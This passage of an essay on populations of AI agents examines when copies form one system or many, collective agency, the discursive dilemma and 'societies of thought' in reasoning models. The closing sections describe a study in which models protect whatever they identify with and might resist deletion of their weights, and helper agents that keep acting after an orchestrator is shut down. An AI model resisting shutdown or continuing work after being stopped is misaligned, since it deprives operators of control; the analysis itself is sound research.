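In another setting, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. The request nearly always reached the agent that completed the purchase, but in a third to a half of cases the agent had not yet read the message when it paid. With Opus 5, 73% of previously failed attempts succeeded when payment was blocked until the agent had read everything, compared with 46% from simply rerunning them. The right remedy depends on what has gone wrong. Making one agent responsible for payment hardly helped, because that agent could still pay before reading the messages.

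### Conditions that favour organisation

Repeated contact is the closest thing to a requirement for undesigned organisations to form. The letter-choosing agents met many times, the guessing groups got a response after every guess, and the members of the AI Village returned to the same chat each day. Moltbook had far more agents than all of these combined, but most spoke only once.

Memory also matters, but it can be small and private. A private record of five turns was enough for a population to agree on a letter. In some kinds of work, a shared record can replace conversation. Paliskara and colleagues also tested a medical clinic in which agents could read shared notes about patients. With four of the five models, teams that could not send messages did at least as well there as teams that could. But a record has no effect on agents that do not read it. Every agent on Moltbook can read the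 posts there, and the personal assistants could have read the crucial message before they paid.

Agents can form a convention without a common task, as long as each gains by matching its partner. The clearer cases of divided labour all involved a common aim, and agents with competing users coordinated badly until someone gave them a procedure or a leader. But the sepsis teams had a common task and a shared folder, and nobody took responsibility for the overall result. Agents seem to adopt shared habits more readily than they take on unassigned duties.

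Nobody has yet varied contact, memory and purpose one at a time in the same population, so their relative importance is uncertain. Many companies will give their agents all three. For example, agents that work on related jobs for weeks and keep their notes in the same folder have what they need to begin organising, even if the company intended each to work alone.

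## When is a population of AIs one system, and when is it many?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff say "Agent-4 thinks" when they mean 300,000 copies. Few people would talk this way about copies of a chatbot simultaneously answering strangers' questions, although those copies are just as alike. Bostrom treated integration as a matter of degree, with members merging until it makes more sense to speak of one mind. How integrated a population is depends on several features, which need not occur together.

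### Six criteria

Copies with the same weights have the same skills and tendencies, but they may not act together. Opposing lawyers in a lawsuit can each use a copy of the same model. Shared context or memory lets one copy use what another has learned. Members with a shared goal have the same idea of success, but rival laboratories can share a goal too.

Fast communication helps a group stay consistent, but what counts as fast depends on how quickly the members think. A one-second delay makes no difference to two people exchanging emails, but a copy of the superintelligent AI in Dean's forecast would write 500 words in that time. A group may also have one point of decision, a member or procedure that settles what the whole group does. The last criterion is whether a part can disagree with the rest, and whether the rest can carry on without it.

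| | One model serving millions of users | An orchestrator with helpers | The Agent-4 collective | A market of agents from different firms | One model reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | yes | often | yes | mostly no | yes |
| Shared context or memory | no | extracts and reports | shared memory banks | no, only offers and prices | yes |
| Shared goal | same tendencies, different tasks | yes | yes, in the story | no | yes |
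| Communication | none | text messages | very fast | messages and payments | immediate, within one text |
| One point of decision | no | the orchestrator | a chain of command | no | the final answer |
| Can parts disagree? | yes, without knowing it | yes, until the orchestrator decides | yes, about plans | yes, routinely | only as steps in its reasoning |
| If one part stops | the others are unaffected | a helper is easy to replace, the orchestrator less so | almost no effect | a competitor can fill the gap | there is no separate part to stop |

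The model reasoning alone looks like one system on every row, and the market looks like many on nearly every row. The chatbot fully meets only the first criterion. An orchestrator and its helpers may not meet even that one. Cursor's cheapest swarm, for example, used one company's model to plan and another's to do the work. Yet that swarm built a single program, while the chatbot's copies don't work together on anything. So how a group is organised seems to matter more than whether its members are identical.

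For some purposes, there is no need to decide whether a population of AIs is one system or many. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, and they set the bar this high to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. They note that a single ASI may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. On the human side, they likewise count the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether it comes from one brilliant member or from a team.

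Genewein and colleagues drew inspiration from a theoretical measure devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also co-wrote the report. It scores a system by its average performance across all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. This kind of score depends only on what the system does, so a million copies and one enormous model would get the same score if they behaved identically. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of people no longer improves its performance. They rejected it, partly because it could mislead readers into thinking that people would have no role left.

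This approach works for measuring ability, but it does not help predict whether the copies will agree with each other or what will happen if someone switches one off.

### When a group has a view of its own

Philosophers had already asked this question about companies, courts and governments. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some groups are agents in their own right. As *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) summarises the conditions, the group must have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Its members need not share its beliefs or aims. A company can close a factory to protect its profits because it expects demand to fall, even if most of its employees expect demand to rise.

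The discursive dilemma shows why we can't simply equate a group's beliefs with what most of its members believe. Suppose that three agents on the kidney project vote on whether a compound slows scarring (P), whether it is safe (Q), and whether both are true (P and Q). The project will start a trial only if the answer to the last question is yes.

| | P: it slows scarring | Q: it is safe | P and Q |
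|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each agent's opinions are consistent. Most agents accept that the compound works and most accept that it is safe, but most deny that it is both. List and Pettit proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers for every combination of opinions if it treats all members equally and settles every claim in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that claim.

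Adding members makes this contradiction more likely in at least one simple case. If three agents each decided P and Q by tossing coins, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible outcomes, or about 9% of the time. In a very large group the figure approaches 25%. P and Q would both win a majority about a quarter of the time, but the majority would still reject "P and Q" because only about a quarter of the members would accept both.

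One way to avoid the inconsistency is to vote only on P and Q and deduce the rest. The kidney project would then start the trial, although two of its three agents believe that it should not. List and Pettit saw this kind of gap as a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right, because nobody can work out the group's position on a question just from the members' positions on that question. Alternatively, an orchestrator can hear from the other agents and reach a consistent decision alone. The group's view is then the view of one member, which may have read only summaries.

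Identical copies avoid the dilemma if they all give the same answers. The majority view is then every copy's view, so it is consistent if each copy is, no matter how many copies there are. Copies with the same weights and the same context will usually agree, but they can differ on close decisions because language models normally generate text with some randomness.

The problem returns when copies of one model have different contexts. Suppose A, B and C are such copies. B has read a worrying toxicology report, C has read about a failed attempt to repeat the key experiment, and A has read neither. On each claim, the two copies that haven't seen the evidence against it outvote the one that has, so the majority accepts both P and Q. If all three had read both documents, they would probably reject both claims.

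Copies can pool their evidence this way more easily than people can, as long as the combined evidence fits into one context. If each copy has read a million tokens of laboratory records, the group will have to go back to summaries and votes.

### A causal test

Jørgensen and colleagues define a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with a goal successfully predicts its behaviour, whatever its members believe. People already do this informally when they talk about what a country wants. The paper makes the idea exact by comparing two causal models of the same group.

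The detailed model contains all the members, with their choices, their goals and the chance events that affect them. The simple model replaces the members with a single agent. A translation rule, τ (tau), converts outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one. A second rule, ω (omega), does the same for changes that someone might make, such as altering a reward. For every change y that ω covers, the two models have to match:

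τ(outcomes for the members after change y) = outcomes for the single agent after change ω(y)

The outcomes are those in which every agent has finished adjusting to the change. If chance affects the outcomes, their probabilities must match too.

The requirement about changes adds to intuition because anyone can choose a goal that fits a group's past behaviour, but it is much harder to find one that also predicts what the group will do when its circumstances change. Anything at all behaves like an agent that is equally satisfied with every outcome, so Jørgensen and colleagues count something as a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour responds to some change.

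Their main example is a common type of AI system that learns by trial and error, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor maximises the critic's prediction, while the critic minimises its own errors, so neither part maximises the reward itself. Suppose one action is rewarded 30% of the time and another 60%. The critic learns these figures and the actor chooses the second action. If an engineer changes the task so that the first action is rewarded 80% of the time, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches.

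A single agent pursuing the reward would have made the same choices. The paper proves that the match is exact in a one-step version of the system, so the two parts form a collective agent with a goal that neither part has. This explains why the whole system has an incentive to influence its surroundings, although a standard analysis of each part suggests that neither does.

A shared goal is not enough to make two agents into one. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets one point if both choose 0, two if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 because either would lose a point by switching alone. But they count as a collective agent if each chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to its choice. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such differences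 in reasoning may be particularly relevant to AI agents, which may interact with copies of themselves.

The paper also shows that unity can be a matter of degree. In a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens, people voted on how much pollution their country should produce. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, then tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. The predictions had 89% less error than a forecast of no change when each country adopted the median vote, but 9% more when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. Evidently, a single decision-maker does not make a group behave as one agent if a different member may decide each time.

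The simulation is deliberately simple, and the theory describes groups whose behaviour has stabilised, which may not include agents that are still learning. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language-model agents only as a future application. Running the test on a thousand of them would require repeatedly changing their circumstances and recording how the whole group responded. That would be expensive, but a researcher could restart the copies from the same saved state each time.

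### The case for one and the case for many

Suppose a firm wants a model to check 100 contracts. One copy could check them in turn and keep notes, or a coordinator could give one contract to each of 100 copies and collect their notes. Either way, the same weights process the same documents. If the first arrangement is one model working for a long time, the second looks like the same model using its inference compute (the computing power spent on running it) all at once.

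Hardware does not mark a boundary either, because a data centre may spread one conversation across several chips or run many conversations on one chip at once. Whether an AI company reports using one agent for a hundred hours or a hundred agents for an hour may depend on little more than how its software divides the job.

This argument is convincing when the parts of a job do not affect one another, but weaker when they do. Suppose the copy checking contract 12 writes to a supplier, which then raises its prices, while the copy checking contract 40 is still using the old price list. A single copy working through the contracts in order would have known about the change. The hundred copies have not communicated since they started, so someone has to notice the conflict.

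Copies that work for weeks on separate problems and keep separate notes will also start the next job with different assumptions. Copies that work for different people may not share a task at all. If one copy negotiates a house sale for the buyer and another for the seller, a good result for one may be a bad result for the other, so the two are not one model thinking harder about a question.

On balance, copies can be described as one system when they share a task and report everything important to a coordinator. That description fails when they have private information or answer to different people. Even then, they are more interchangeable than human colleagues, because any copy could take over another's work by loading its context, without losing any skill or knowledge. Two copies therefore differ only in their context, which the operator can usually move, merge or delete.

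### What does a user talk to?

The same puzzle arises when one person talks to one chatbot. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that users interact with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether they have real ones. He then asks what kind of thing the quasi-agent is.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasoning. The model itself is a poor candidate for the individual a user talks to, because it is an abstract object, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a service may send one message to a server in New York, the next to Texas and the third to California, and the user would then be talking to three individuals in turn. A more promising candidate is the virtual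 instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on.

Chalmers prefers a slightly different answer, because some services switch between models partway through a conversation. He calls what persists a thread, a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the last. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* describes his comparison with an online shopping cart, which runs on many machines around the world, though the shopper still deals with one real and lasting thing.

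On this view, a chatbot holding a million conversations is a million quasi-agents, and an orchestrator with ten helpers is eleven. The count is less clear when an agent copies itself and its memory, and the copies later combine their results, which Evans and colleagues expect to happen. One thread becomes several with the same past, and it is hard to say whether the agent that continues afterwards is the original, one of the copies or something new.

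The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through a conversation and that the seemingly lasting character is an illusion, because too little besides the transcript connects one step of the computation with the next. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against him that such characters may plausibly have minds.

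Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch by pointing out that when a language model produces a token, it uses stored results of its internal calculations on earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the step after the first 100 tokens draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

If they are right, this also helps explain why a group of copies is usually less unified than one copy. Those internal results connect the steps within a conversation, but most agents can send each other only text. Agents that shared internal results directly, as the copies of Agent-3 do in *AI 2027*, would reduce that difference and strengthen the case for calling them one system.

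Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the view that a single "helpful assistant" mind is present on every server running the model. This view depends on the idea that training gives a model a few stable personas, each with tendencies that stay consistent across conversations. One objection is that two users could tell their copies incompatible things about a recent event, so the single mind would believe both p and not-p. Beckmann and Butlin think this is less strange than it sounds, because a person can also believe different things at different times. But a person who changes her mind can usually remember the earlier belief, while neither copy has access to what the other has heard.

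### A society inside one model

If separate copies can form one agent, a single agent might also contain many parts. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that human minds work this way. In his example of a child building a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder relies on simpler agents to find a block, pick it up and put it in place, while there is another agent, Wrecker, whose goal is to knock the tower down. Minsky's agents are far simpler than AI agents, and none has a mind. He theorised that intelligence comes from how such parts are organised, including how they settle conflicts.

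Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in the text that reasoning models write before they answer. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, is the study of single models that Evans and colleagues used as evidence. Kim's team gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models for comparison. Another AI then counted four features of conversation in the text: questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and attempts to reconcile them.

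DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, the comparable ordinary model, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. These figures account for reasoning models writing more. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 challenged its own assumption about which molecule was involved, while DeepSeek-V3 went straight to a wrong answer.

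To test whether such exchanges improve reasoning, the researchers used a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern in its internal activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model played an arithmetic game. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and it fell to 23.8% when they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction. Strengthening randomly chosen patterns associated with conversation helped much less.

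Evans and colleagues cite a training result in which reasoning became more conversational although this was not rewarded. The result comes mainly from a very small model playing the same game. Models first trained on written dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. For one model the advantage was mostly speed, but for another, the version trained on dialogues reached 40% accuracy while the version trained on monologues levelled off at about 18%.

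These results support a link between a conversational style and better reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that a model contains a society. The training experiments used small models on simple tasks. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results and abandon failed approaches more often, but a single careful thinker does both, and may also voice surprise at a result that seems wrong.

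An AI also decided how many perspectives each text contained. In transcripts of human debates with the names removed, it matched words to the correct speaker 82% of the time when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But those debates did have several speakers, so this accuracy does not show that the AI is right to find several in a text written by one model. Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's imitation of a discussion. Two of them also co-wrote the *Science* essay by Evans and colleagues, which is less cautious and says that the conversational structure causally accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems.

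A society of thought is one system by most of the criteria in the table. Its voices use the same weights and work towards one answer, and they share one text, so none can hide a document from the others. A debate between separate copies can be different because each copy may have evidence that the others lack. One model may be able to provide enough disagreement if that alone is what improves reasoning, but separate contexts are still needed if the benefit comes from separate information.

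### Predictions that depend on the answer

Whether a population of AIs fails all at once depends largely on whether its members share weights. A trick that makes one copy of a chatbot ignore its safety training will probably work on the other copies, even if their users are unconnected. In this respect, a chatbot holding a million separate conversations is close to one system. A market of agents is safer only if its firms use different models, and even then, models from different developers make some of the same errors.

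Whether agents need to bargain depends on whether they share a goal. Copies with the same goal that disagree about a plan need to exchange evidence, and one may give way without receiving anything in return. Agents working for different people may have to make a deal even if they agree on all the facts. A company that treats its agents as one system could therefore be surprised when copies assigned to different departments compete for the same budget. Copies might make deals more easily than unrelated agents if each can predict how the other will reason.

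When one part of a group stops, how much survives depends on where the group keeps its memory and who makes its decisions. Ending one chat destroys only that conversation's context, unless the company has saved it. The Agent-4 collective could lose one of its 300,000 copies with almost no effect, because the others have the same weights and access to the shared memory. Deleting every copy of the weights would stop all the agents at once, however much they had diverged.

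An AI's idea of what it is may affect how it responds to being stopped. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) compares versions of models that identify with different things, such as their weights, a goal or one running instance. Each version tended to protect whatever it identified with. The study predicts that a model that identifies with its weights should accept replacement by an identical copy more readily than one that identifies with a single instance. If so, an agent that identifies with its weights might not resist being switched off while other copies kept running, but might resist deletion of its weights.

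The distinction also matters to anyone trying to stop a group of agents. After an operator shuts down an orchestrator, helpers that already have their instructions may keep sending emails and changing files until someone finds and stops each one. The operator may not expect this, because shutting down a single model doing the same work would end the whole job.
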